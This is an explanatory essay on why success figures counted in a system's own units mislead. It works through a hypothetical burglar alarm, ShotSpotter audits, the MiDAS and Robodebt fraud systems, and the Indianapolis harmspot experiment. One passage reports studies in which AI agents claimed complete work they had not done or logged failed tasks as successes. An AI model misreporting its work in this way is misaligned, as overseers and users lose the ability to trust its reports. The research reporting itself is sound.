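# Evaluating AI systems in the units of their own objective function

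## What it means to report success in a system's own units

Evaluating an AI system in the units of its own objective function means reporting the number its builders designed it to raise or lower as evidence that the system works. The practice is common, largely because the number is already available. Fraud-detection software logs the cases it flags, and an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, finishes with a message that the task is done. A figure drawn from such records can be accurate without showing whether something in the world got better, which is usually what the buyer wanted to know.

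A burglar alarm makes the terms concrete. The alarm is invented, and so are its numbers.

### An alarm that earns points

A company installs its alarm in a chain of 200 shops. Every night, software reads the sensors in each shop and decides whether to call out a guard. The engineers cannot stage a burglary each time they adjust the software, so they give it a score to chase: one point for each alert, minus five for each complaint from a shopkeeper about a false one. In the first year the alarm sends 400 alerts and the shopkeepers make 20 complaints:

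400 × 1 − 20 × 5 = 300 points

This formula is the alarm's *objective function*, the formula whose value builders design or train a system to raise or lower. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists return, fitness, utility and cost among the names other fields use for much the same thing. The paper represents it as a function J that gives each policy (each way the system might behave) a single real number. If J(A) is greater than J(B), policy A is better according to J. A different J would usually rank the policies differently.

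The 300 points are an *internal score*, which is a measure of success expressed in the units of the objective function or built from records that the system itself produces. The *outcome* is what happened to people or things in the world. Here it is the value of the goods that burglars steal, which the chain bought the alarm to reduce. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome. In this case, alerts are a proxy for interrupted burglaries, and complaints are a proxy for guards sent to an empty shop.

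In the second year the engineers make the software more sensitive. It sends 800 alerts, the shopkeepers make 30 complaints, and the score rises to 650. The score is counted correctly, but losses to burglary rise from $500,000 to $520,000 because the guards now have twice as many calls and reach each shop later. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021) reports a similar result from a mathematical model of software that steers analysts towards useful information. How well such software works depends on how people use it as well as on its own properties.

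The alarm company could ask the shops for a stocktake, but some outcomes can't be measured directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers must infer from income, wealth, education and occupation. Anyone who uses income alone has to assume some relationship between income and status, most simply that the two are equal, and also has to make an assumption about errors in the income data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the term "proxy-construct mismatch" for the gap between a measure and what it stands for, such as the gap between a hospital's readmissions and its quality of care.

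### Precision, recall and the missing row

Suppose an observer who misses nothing watches all 200 shops through the first year, which makes 73,000 shop-nights. That observer could fill in four cells:

| | Burglary | No burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 60 | 340 |
| No alert | 40 | 72,560 |

*Precision* is the share of the cases a system flags that it flags correctly, here 60 of 400, or 15%. *Recall* is the share of the cases it should have flagged that it did flag, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Accuracy, the share of nights on which the software was right, is 99.5%, but an alarm that never went off would score 99.9%. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a subtropical city where snow falls on 25 days in a century. A model that predicts "no snow" every day is right 99.93% of the time but has no predictive power.

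The company has no such observer, only a log of 400 alerts and 20 complaints. If it counts every alert without a complaint as correct, it can advertise that 95% of its alerts were right. The true figure is 15%, but most shopkeepers do not phone to complain when a guard comes and finds nothing.

The bottom row is worse because the log has no entries for it. The software stayed silent on those 40 nights because the sensor data did not point to a burglary, and it would need a better detector to list its own misses. The number of misses has to come from another source, such as a stocktake, police reports or a guard sent to shops at random on silent nights. Until then, recall is 60/(60 + M), where M is the unknown number of missed burglaries. The alarm's log would look the same whether M were 0, which gives a recall of 100%, or 540, which gives 10%.

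Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes how doctors screening for prostate cancer recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test exceeds some threshold, so there is little information on how many men below it have cancer. If only the positives get the definitive test, the study will overstate sensitivity, the medical term for recall, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. If no negative case gets that test, recall can't be estimated. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives a hypothetical example in which 82 patients have two kinds of scan for lung cancer and the 21 who are negative on both never have a biopsy, so nobody can work out what fraction of the 82 had the disease.

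### Success in weighted points

A *weighted score* is the sum of counts of different kinds of events, each multiplied by a chosen number of points or dollars. The alarm's 650 points show that it did more of what the formula rewards, at the weights the engineers picked, but not whether anyone else would pick those weights. Between the two years the alarm added 400 alerts and 10 complaints, so the score changed by 400 − 10p, where p is the penalty in points per complaint. With a penalty above 40 points, the score would have fallen.

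The total also hides the mix of alerts and complaints. An alarm with 650 alerts and no complaints would score 650 too, but a shopkeeper would find it quite different to use. Police analysts who add up crimes in harm points face the same two difficulties, and their choice of weights matters far more.

### Success as few self-flagged errors

A *self-flagged error* is one that is counted only if the system, its operator or its customer reports it. The company's 95% reflects only self-flagged errors, and it rises to 96% in the second year, when 770 of 800 alerts draw no complaint. If the alarm caught 62 burglaries that year, its precision fell by about half, to 8%. A low count of self-flagged errors shows only that few people complained or that the system seldom admitted failure, so buyers of gunshot detectors, for instance, have to find out by other means how many errors there were.

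More data will not correct such a count. Jacobs and Wallach use height to explain why. If measurement errors are spread evenly around zero, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. But on dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so the average of a million self-reports would be very precise but too high.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures how far AI agents' reports of their work can differ from what they did. The researchers asked agents built on twelve models to review every file in a folder, then checked the logs to see which files the agents had opened. The test was lenient, since one line unique to a file was enough to count it as opened. The agent left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs, and it disclosed this in only 152 of them.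 Relying on the agents' own admissions would therefore put the rate of incomplete reviews at 13%, when it was 68%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything.

That test used set tasks. In ordinary use, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 work reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37%. Older models also did not report most of their failures. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 1,879 failed attempts in which the agent had to record "success" or "fail" in a database. The agents recorded "fail" in 454 of them, or 24%.

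These undisclosed errors are of two kinds, which need different checks. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, the agents' logs showed that files had gone unread, so an audit can find these errors with fairly little effort. In other cases the log is wrong. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent that submitted a product return in a web shop, received a forged message that the submission had succeeded, and declared the job finished without checking the order's status. Its log up to then showed no failure, so someone had to look at the order to find the error.

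Independent checking may also make false claims of success less common. In simulated customer-service tasks, Advani found that agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in 3% of failed telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could verify the agent's actions. Advani acknowledges that one such setting is not enough to establish what caused the difference.

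### Success as accurate prediction of a record

Many systems predict a *label*, the entry in a past record that the developers treat as the right answer. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, note that research on combining human and machine decisions often calls such labels "ground truth" and measures improvement against them, although the decision-makers care about something broader. The evaluator wants the average of ℓ(Y\*, f(X)), where f(X) is the prediction, Y\* is the outcome of interest and ℓ is the penalty for being wrong. The data contain only a proxy Y, so the evaluator computes the average of ℓ(Y, f(X)) and treats the two as the same. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) calls this approach common but brittle, since the result can depend heavily on the choice of proxy.

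The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted their medical costs. It predicted costs well, and a given score meant roughly the same spending for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients.

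In the records, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because not everyone who needs care receives it. When the researchers simulated a selection that removed the gap in health, the Black share of automatically enrolled patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Buyers would have got little help from an outside evaluation, because the Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, and it also measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

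High accuracy in predicting a label shows that the system can predict that label. If the label is the cost of a patient's care, an insurer drawing up next year's budget can rely on the accuracy figure, because cost is the outcome it needs to predict. A hospital would be wrong to treat the same figure as a measure of how well the system predicts illness.

### Goodhart's law, overfitting and fraud

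Readers who know the field will think here of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. The British economist Charles Goodhart put forward the idea in 1975, writing about monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it roughly this general form in 1997. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split it into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. All four can happen to the alarm:

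- Regressional: the proxy differs from the goal, so the version with the top score is partly the version that happened to meet patient shopkeepers.
- Extremal: the relationship changes at the extremes. A few more alerts help, and thousands more exhaust the guards.
- Causal: the company moves the proxy without moving the goal, for instance by taking the complaints number off its website.
- Adversarial: somebody games the proxy, as a salesman might by setting off alerts on purpose.

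The severity of Goodhart's law depends partly on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats this question formally.

The alarm's 95% figure was already wrong in the first week, before anyone had tuned anything, because an alert that draws no complaint is not necessarily correct. This differs from Goodhart's law, which describes a measure that gets worse when people optimize for it. The two problems compound each other when a company trains its system on a number and then advertises it, because this adds pressure to optimize a measure that was already wrong.

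Overfitting is a different fault, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data and does badly on new cases. The standard remedy is to test the model on data that the developers held back. Obermeyer and colleagues trained their own models on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. A model that predicted cost and one that predicted active chronic conditions both performed reasonably well on the held-back patients. Yet the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black under the cost model and 26.7% Black under the chronic conditions model. Held-back data carry the same label as the training data, so testing on them reproduces any gap between that label and what it is meant to measure.

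None of this requires fraud. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming by whether the agent did the work it reported, regardless of intent. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that people can measure a quantity consistently and report it accurately even when it doesn't capture the capability under discussion. An honest vendor with a careful statistician can therefore produce a misleading figure, and a buyer who looks only for dishonesty will miss it.

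### What internal scores are good for

The objection applies to only one use of internal scores, and they are hard to replace for several others. Training requires a number that a computer can produce millions of times, and engineers can't wait a year for burglary losses after each adjustment. To debug the system, they need details from the alarm's log that a stocktake doesn't provide. The log also gives early warning of faults, since a sensor has probably failed if alerts from one shop drop to zero overnight. Lin and colleagues defend operational data as valuable for detecting incidents, debugging and improving systems.

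Internal scores can also make it easy to compare versions. If two versions run in the same shops and the shopkeepers complain about the same fraction of each version's false alerts, the version with fewer complaints per alert is more precise. This condition no longer held in the alarm's second year, when shopkeepers got used to false alerts and stopped phoning about them.

The comparison also covers only what the engineers varied. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) imagine two clinics that use the same language model. One passes on the model's first answer, and the other has the model ask about medications and allergies before answering. A score for the model alone is identical for both clinics, though their patients get different advice. Vishwarupe and colleagues still consider such scores useful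 for what they measure.

### Four questions for any figure

Suppose the alarm company's brochure now reads "96% accurate, up from 95%". A buyer can put four questions to it.

- What is the unit? Alerts without a complaint, as a share of all alerts. The chain wanted to lose fewer goods, and no goods appear in the figure.
- Who counted? The company did, from its own log, and shopkeepers supplied the errors when they felt like phoning.
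- What could not be counted? Burglaries on silent nights, and false alerts that nobody complained about.
- Compared with what? With the same alarm a year earlier. The brochure offers no *comparator* outside the product, such as similar shops without the alarm or the same shops before the company installed it.

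## Tracing who counted the errors: gunshot detection and benefit-fraud systems

Of those four questions, "Who counted?" takes the most work to answer. A buyer can write a success figure as a fraction, then trace the numerator and denominator back to the entries that a person or a machine recorded. ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector that more than 170 police departments were using by 2024, is a good example because its maker, SoundThinking, claims 97% accuracy, and several cities have published enough of their own records to test that claim.

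### How an alert comes to count as correct

ShotSpotter's microphones sit on buildings and streetlights. When they pick up a loud bang, software classifies the sound and triangulates its source. An employee in one of two review centres listens to the recording, looks at the waveform and either publishes an alert or dismisses the sound, ideally within 60 seconds. If there is an alert, police officers drive to the spot and search for shell casings, victims and witnesses.

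According to Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), what police find affects the accuracy figure only if someone at the department reports a possible error to SoundThinking. The company then opens a ticket, reviews the incident and rules on it. It may conclude that nobody fired a gun, that it dismissed real gunfire, that the sensors missed a shot, or that the alert's location was more than 25 metres off. It may also reject the report.

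The company's computers tally the alerts, and each alert counts as correct unless a customer reports an error and the company agrees. ShotSpotter published 270,367 alerts in 2022, and customers said that 0.36% of them were false, or about 970 across every city with the system.

*The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter* (Matthews, Murray and Dean, 2022) cites figures from Chicago police records that the city's Inspector General published in 2021. Chicago received 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. In 45,620 of them, or 91%, officers found no evidence of a gun crime, such as a victim, witness, blood, gun or casing. Those alerts weren't necessarily false, but officers who find an empty street often can't tell whether somebody fired a gun. They then have no definite error to report, and the alert is counted as a success.

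### What the auditors audited

SoundThinking commissioned Edgeworth to check its accuracy figure. Edgeworth found that the company's monthly scorecards matched the underlying data, and it recalculated the figure as 97.42% for 2019, 97.70% for 2020, 97.82% for 2021 and 97.63% for 2022. The data were the company's list of alerts, its customers' error reports and the company's own rulings on those reports.

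In its *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), Edgeworth Analytics tested how much customers who seldom report errors could inflate the system's measured accuracy. The auditors first removed the tenth of customers who reported least, which lowered measured accuracy for 2019 from 97.39% to 96.65%. They then assumed instead that these customers had reported as often as the customer at the tenth percentile, and that every extra report was a false alert. Accuracy again fell by less than one percentage point.

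The test can't do what the buyer needs, though. Roughly nine in ten customers report more than a customer at the tenth percentile does, and even the most diligent department reports only the errors it has recognised. If officers everywhere leave most false alerts unreported, every version of the calculation undercounts errors.

Edgeworth audited the arithmetic, which is useful because it rules out the possibility that the company invented its totals or dropped inconvenient tickets from its scorecards. An audit of outcomes would start with a sample of alerts, for which an investigator would try to establish what made each noise, and a list of shootings compiled without the system.

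Matthews and colleagues draw on IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for testing software, which distinguishes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the testers form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. Managerial independence means they choose what to test, and financial independence means the developer doesn't control their budget. Edgeworth is a separate firm, but SoundThinking commissioned the work and supplied the records. The customers who report ShotSpotter's errors are police departments, which Matthews and colleagues would also exclude as testers of forensic software because police have a stake in its acceptance.

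### A contract formula that false alerts improve

New York's police department, the NYPD, wrote a performance standard into its contract when it renewed in 2021. The city's elected auditor examined it in the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024). From March 2022 ShotSpotter had to detect 90% of outdoor, unsuppressed gunfire in each borough. If it fell short in at least two months of a quarter, the NYPD received a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. The contract measures performance as

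published alerts / (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

A missed incident is a confirmed outdoor shooting that the sensors didn't detect. A false negative is a shooting that the sensors detected but the software or a reviewer dismissed. Either one enters the formula only if the police learn of the shooting some other way, usually from a 911 call or a patrol, and tell the company.

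In Manhattan in February 2022, the month before the target took effect, ShotSpotter published 105 alerts, missed 25 incidents and had 5 false negatives:

105 / (105 + 25 + 5) = 78%

The contract's wording describes recall, which counts only correct alerts in the numerator, but this formula counts every alert there. If the reviewers had published another 105 alerts that month, all triggered by fireworks, the score would have been 210/240, or 87.5%. Adding 165 false alerts instead would have raised it to exactly 90%, with the same 30 shootings still undetected. The Comptroller doesn't accuse the company of padding its alerts, but the formula doesn't penalize it.

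The formula also uses two standards of proof. A shooting that ShotSpotter missed counts against the company only if it is confirmed, whereas an alert counts in its favour without confirmation. The score could be far lower if only confirmed shootings counted on both sides. If police had confirmed 13% of Manhattan's 105 alerts, the rate the auditors found for the whole city in June 2023, the result would be 14/(14 + 30), or 32%. Using a citywide rate from another year is a guess, but it gives an idea of how much the 78% depends on unverified alerts.

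### Between 13% and 95%

The auditors reviewed the NYPD's own tracking report for June 2023, when officers responded to 940 alerts. Officers confirmed 122 as shootings, based on evidence such as casings, video, a witness, a victim or a 911 call. They classed 47 as unfounded, meaning that something else, such as firecrackers, had made the noise. The other 771 were unconfirmed.

Precision depends on what those 771 were. If a share q of them was real gunfire, then

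precision = (122 + 771q) / 940

If none of the unconfirmed alerts were gunfire (q = 0), precision is 13%. If half were, it is 54%, and if all were (q = 1), it is 95%. Quoting 13% as ShotSpotter's accuracy therefore assumes that every unconfirmed alert was false, while the company's own method assumes that nearly all of them were real. Precision reaches 90% only if 94% of the unconfirmed alerts were real.

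Officers judged 5% of the alerts unfounded in that one month, about fourteen times the share of false alerts in the national audit for 2022. New York may have had an unusual month, but it seems more likely that officers often close an alert as unfounded without sending the company an error report. In Pittsburgh, the City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) reports that 25% of alerts were unfounded, although police may use "unfounded" loosely.

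The NYPD objected to judging the system by confirmed shootings because the department's tracking report records only what officers find on the first visit, and detectives may confirm a shooting later. The auditors couldn't test this because the department doesn't track later confirmations. SoundThinking (2024) replied in a letter to the Comptroller that a lack of evidence doesn't show there was no shot. Revolvers don't eject casings, a gunman in a car takes the casings with him, and witnesses may refuse to talk. The company attached recordings from incidents that officers never confirmed, which in its view anyone would recognise as gunfire.

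All of this is reasonable, and it rules out treating 13% as the answer. But it doesn't support the 97% figure either. If officers at the scene often can't tell whether there was a shot, their not reporting an error doesn't show that the alert was right.

The company's other main argument is that most gunfire is never reported to 911, so a missing call is weak evidence of a false alert. Edgeworth's audits open with a Brookings figure that 88% of gunshot incidents go unreported, which comes from the economists Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac. Topper and Ferrazares (2023) explain in *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times* that Carr and Doleac used ShotSpotter's data as their measure of underlying gunfire. Any false alert in those data would count as an unreported shooting and inflate the 88%. Of the 122 shootings that police confirmed in New York, 33 (27%) had no 911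 call. This share is probably too low, because a call can itself confirm a shooting. The true share could lie anywhere between the two, and the 88% can't serve as independent support for the detector whose data produced it.

### What outside evaluators found

A city that buys gunshot detection wants accurate alerts, and also hopes that police will arrive sooner, arrest more people and prevent some shootings. A good result on one of these doesn't guarantee a good result on the next.

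On detection, the most useful count comes from Durham, North Carolina, because it starts from people who were shot. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* counted 52 incidents in the covered area that left someone wounded or dead during a one-year pilot. ShotSpotter issued alerts for 26 of them, and residents reported 50 to 911. The system is designed only for outdoor gunfire, but the evaluation traced eight of the 26 misses to human or system error. Excluding the other 18 misses, ShotSpotter issued alerts for 26 of 34 incidents, or 76%.

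As a rough comparison, Durham police confirmed about 9% of notifications from ShotSpotter alone, 28% of those from a 911 call alone and 44% of those from both. *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025), which studied another city in the same state, counted an alert as confirmed if any of some twenty fields in the police worksheet held supporting information. Of the 771 ShotSpotter-only alerts, 183 (24%) met that generous test, compared with 67% of alerts when somebody had also phoned. The evaluation had no outcome data for 911 calls without an alert. The city had set up detailed record-keeping for ShotSpotter but nothing similar for the old system, so it could not compare the two properly.

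Pittsburgh did have comparable records, and its City Controller concluded that alerts were slightly more productive than 911 calls, by 63% to 61%. The auditors counted arrests and written reports as productive, but also calls that officers closed with "no report needed", which made up 45% of all alerts. Only 16% of alerts led to a report and about 1% to an arrest, an assist or a warning, so it would be badly wrong to read 63% as the share of alerts that turned out to be crimes. ShotSpotter still did slightly better than 911 calls, 14% of which led to a report.

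The system does best on speed. Fayetteville's police dispatched officers more than two minutes sooner after an alert than after a 911 call alone, and the officers arrived about two minutes sooner. In Pittsburgh, the time from report to dispatch was about 63% shorter. The gain depends heavily on the comparison. In New York's public data, ShotSpotter appeared to save five minutes, but the 911 figure covered every critical call, including robberies and burglaries. When the New York City Comptroller compared alerts only with 911 calls about outdoor gunfire, the gap shrank to 1 minute 38 seconds. The NYPD points out that this comparison leaves out the time people take to call 911, which nobody can measure.

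Faster responses to alerts may also slow responses to 911 calls. Chicago was sending officers to about 70 alerts a day, which took about 75 officer-hours. Twelve of its 22 police districts got ShotSpotter on different dates in 2017 and 2018, so Topper and Ferrazares could compare each district's change with the change in districts that didn't have it yet. For the most urgent 911 calls, dispatch took about a minute longer after the rollout, an increase of 23%, and officers arrived nearly two minutes later. The chance of an arrest on those calls fell by 8% to 9%. The delays were worst when few officers were on duty, which fits the explanation that alerts were taking up their time. Arrival times were missing for about 45% of calls, so the dispatch result is more reliable than the arrival result. The study has since come out in the *Journal of Human Resources* as *The Unintended Consequences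 of Policing Technology* (2026).

Chicago switched the system off in September 2024, and UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that urgent responses then became 4.2 minutes faster in the areas where the sensors had been. This is much weaker evidence because, as City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* points out, it compares the six months before the shutdown with the six months after, which are mostly summer and mostly winter.

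Results on arrests are mixed. Durham's evaluators credited ShotSpotter with seven additional incidents that led to an arrest, an increase of 32%, and 71 more in which police collected casings or other evidence. *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the system in Chicago and Kansas City. According to Piza's summary of the findings, police there recovered more guns but did not solve a larger share of gun crimes.

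None of these evaluations found that fewer people were shot. Piza reports no effect on fatal or non-fatal shootings in either city, and Durham's evaluators couldn't tell whether there was one. In Fayetteville, gun incidents fell across the city but stayed fairly level in the ShotSpotter zones. Pittsburgh recorded just over 200 gunshot injuries a year before the system expanded into parts of all six police zones in 2018, and 200 a year afterwards. But the sensors cover only about a third of the city, and a simple before-and-after comparison could hide an effect in either direction.

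Gunshot detection might save people who have already been shot. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab estimate that it saves about 85 victims a year in Chicago, mainly because help reaches them sooner. But Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* mentions a study of Camden, New Jersey, which found that faster ambulances didn't change mortality. Deaths among people with gunshot wounds would be a fair test of the claim, and hospitals already record them.

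### Fraud findings booked as savings

A ShotSpotter alert counts as correct if nobody disputes it. Two government systems for detecting benefit fraud also counted undisputed cases as correct, and each of those cases brought in money.

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' statements with employers' records and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two disagreed. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using. A claimant who didn't answer in time could be found guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The claimant then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. Meanwhile, the fund that received the agency's penalties and interest grew from a few million dollars to well over $100 million.

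By its own measures, the agency was catching far more fraud. Under pressure from lawsuits and Congress, it reviewed its findings from 2013 to 2015. It found that 85% of 40,195 findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The automated findings therefore had a precision of 15%, in the sense used for the burglar alarm. Appeals had not revealed how many findings were wrong, because people who never saw a notice had no reason to appeal.

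Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, miscalculated welfare debts by averaging people's income. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office held annual totals, so the scheme divided each total by 26. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, would average $1,000 a fortnight and so appear to have hidden $1,000 of income in each fortnight on benefits. Anyone who disagreed had to produce payslips, sometimes from years earlier. If they didn't, the scheme charged them a debt based on the average.

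The Australian government counted the money it expected to recover through Robodebt as budget savings. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement covering about $1.76 billion in debts the scheme had unlawfully raised against some 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission compared projected savings of about $4.7 billion with an actual net cost of about $565 million.

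Robodebt's error was to treat a person's annual income divided by 26 as what they had earned in a given fortnight. An auditor who checked only the division would have passed the system, but payslips or bank statements for a few hundred cases would have exposed the error before the letters went out.

### Tracing a figure

The same steps work for a detector, a fraud system or any other product that comes with a percentage.

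1. Write the figure as a fraction, with the actual counts.
2. For each count, find the record, the person or machine that makes the entry, and what they gain or lose by making it.
3. Ask what happens to a case when nobody does anything. If it becomes a success, find out how many cases got there that way.
4. Recalculate with every undecided case counted as an error, then with every one counted as correct. If the two results are far apart, quote both.
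5. Look for a record of the outcome that neither the vendor nor the operator keeps, such as hospital admissions or payslips, and follow some cases through it by hand. Include cases the system didn't flag.

Some warning signs are visible before the tracing begins. A document can't support a claim about accuracy if it gives no count of false alarms or includes only errors found through complaints. An auditor's name adds little support if the auditor saw only the vendor's file.

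In November 2026, Chicago's council gave the city's procurement chief 30 days to award a contract for a ShotSpotter replacement or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). On December 2, the Phoenix council voted 8 to 1 to spend up to $6.1 million over five years on FireFLY, a rival system. The main figure in its favour is a drop of about 30% in response times in the targeted areas, from 18 minutes to 12 (Buchanan, 2026, *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*).

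That figure comes from an internal evaluation by the police department that uses the system. A council member tracing it would want to know which calls went into each average, when timing began, and whether response times also fell in neighbourhoods without sensors. A police commander told Buchanan that crime had dropped in the targeted areas too, but that too many things had changed to credit FireFLY with the drop. Axios, which published the story, asked for the department's more recent evaluations and had not received them when the council voted.

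## Taking a weighted score apart: harm points in policing and reward points in driving

A figure based on honest records can still mislead if it adds up different kinds of events. Police researchers add robberies to drug overdoses, and engineers who train driving software add crashes to metres of progress. As with the burglar alarm's points, the total depends partly on the weights they choose.

### Why police analysts weight crimes

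In a plain crime count, a stolen bicycle and a murder each count as one crime. Ratcliffe, in *Towards an Index for Harm-Focused Policing* (2014), charted ten years of serious crime in Philadelphia. Thefts dominated the chart, while homicides and rapes were so few that they barely showed. A commander could lower the count by guarding company car parks, regardless of what happened to rarer and worse crimes.

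A *crime harm index* weights each offence by its gravity. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman proposed using the number of days in prison that sentencing guidelines recommend for a first offender. If the guidelines recommend 20 days for a burglary, 15 burglaries add 300 points. Sherman defends this choice partly on democratic grounds, because sentencing guidelines, unlike weights invented by academics, have usually gone through public debate. Researchers have built versions for California, Western Australia, Denmark, New Zealand and Ireland.

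Other indices take their weights from opinion surveys, from the sentences courts actually hand down, or from estimates of what each crime costs society. These weights differ widely. In Ratcliffe's comparison, a homicide counts as much as 2 robberies on Pennsylvania's scale of offence gravity, 12 on Canada's crime severity index and 128 in one set of cost estimates. A city with 20 fewer robberies and one more homicide would have a better harm score on the first two scales and a much worse one on the third.

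Ratcliffe prefers sentencing scales to dollars. Cost estimates need adjusting for inflation, they lump all robberies together, and the costs of some of the worst crimes, such as sexual offences against children, are hard to calculate. But on Pennsylvania's sentencing scale, which runs from 1 to 15, the punishments don't rise in even steps, so an offence that scores 14 isn't twice as grave as one that scores 7 in any exact sense.

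### The Indianapolis experiment

Carter, Mohler and colleagues, in *The Indianapolis Harmspot Policing Experiment* (2021), used a harm index to direct police patrols and to judge whether the patrols worked. They measured harm in dollars because Indiana's sentencing guidelines have too few grades and assign no sentence to an overdose or a suicide attempt. Their table lists the cost of 13 kinds of event, including $3,523 for a larceny (theft without force or a break-in), $3,922 for an overdose, $7,864 for a vehicle crash, $19,537 for an aggravated assault, $21,398 for a robbery and $41,247 for a rape.

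The city's police department has 78 patrol beats. The researchers ranked them by the total cost of events over the previous two years, paired beats that were next to each other in the ranking, and randomly assigned one beat in each pair to the new method. The trial ran for 100 days in the summer of 2019.

In the treatment beats, software forecast how often each kind of event would happen in each small square of the map over the next three hours. It multiplied each forecast by the cost in the table and added up the results, so a 1% chance of a robbery contributed $214. An app then showed officers the three squares with the highest expected cost, which the researchers called harmspots. In the control beats, the app showed hotspots, the three squares with the most expected violent crime, with every violent crime counted equally. Officers visited these places between calls, for about ten minutes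 at a time.

Officers also did different things at the two kinds of place. At hotspots they nearly always patrolled by car. At harmspots, they spent 2,227 of the 3,063 main visits parked in a marked car where drivers would see it, and another 499 on foot patrol, handing out leaflets about data-driven policing. Because both the places and the police activity differed, the trial can't show how much of any difference in results came from choosing places by harm.

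To measure success, the researchers went back to the same cost table. They added up the cost of the events that occurred in each square in each three-hour window and fitted a regression, which in outline is

harm = constant + a × visits + b × visits in treatment beats + adjustments

The adjustments account for each square's earlier harm and for harmspots being costlier to begin with. The estimate of a was +$50.27, so each visit to a hotspot was associated with $50.27 more harm. The estimate of b was −$88.86, so a visit to a harmspot was associated with $38.59 less harm per 10.4-minute activity (50.27 − 88.86 = −38.59).

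Multiplying the benefit per visit by 3,063 visits gives the study's total of $118,232. Carter and colleagues call that benefit per visit marginal and point out that it wouldn't free any money in a police budget. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of an online guide to policing research, repeats both dollar figures and rates the study "very rigorous" with "mixed effects".

### How firm the headline is

The study reports a p-value of 0.03, below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. But that p-value is for b, the $89 difference between a harmspot visit and a hotspot visit. More than half of that difference comes from the apparent rise in harm at hotspots, which was not itself significant. The $38.6 is a + b, and the paper doesn't give its standard error (how far chance alone tends to move an estimate).

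The published table allows an approximation, which is not the paper's own. The treatment and control beats share very little in this regression, so a and a + b are nearly independent estimates, and b is the difference between them. When two estimates are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances:

Var(b) ≈ Var(a + b) + Var(a)

Var(a + b) ≈ 40.82² − 30.29² ≈ 749

The headline effect is $38.6 less harm per visit, with a standard error of about $27 (the square root of 749) and a 95% interval from $92 less harm to $15 more. Carter and colleagues also give standard errors that account for the randomisation of whole beats. Using those, the standard error of the headline effect is about $23 and the interval runs from $84 less harm to $7 more. The effect is not significant with either standard error. Over all 3,063 visits, the wider interval runs from $282,000 less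 harm to $46,000 more.

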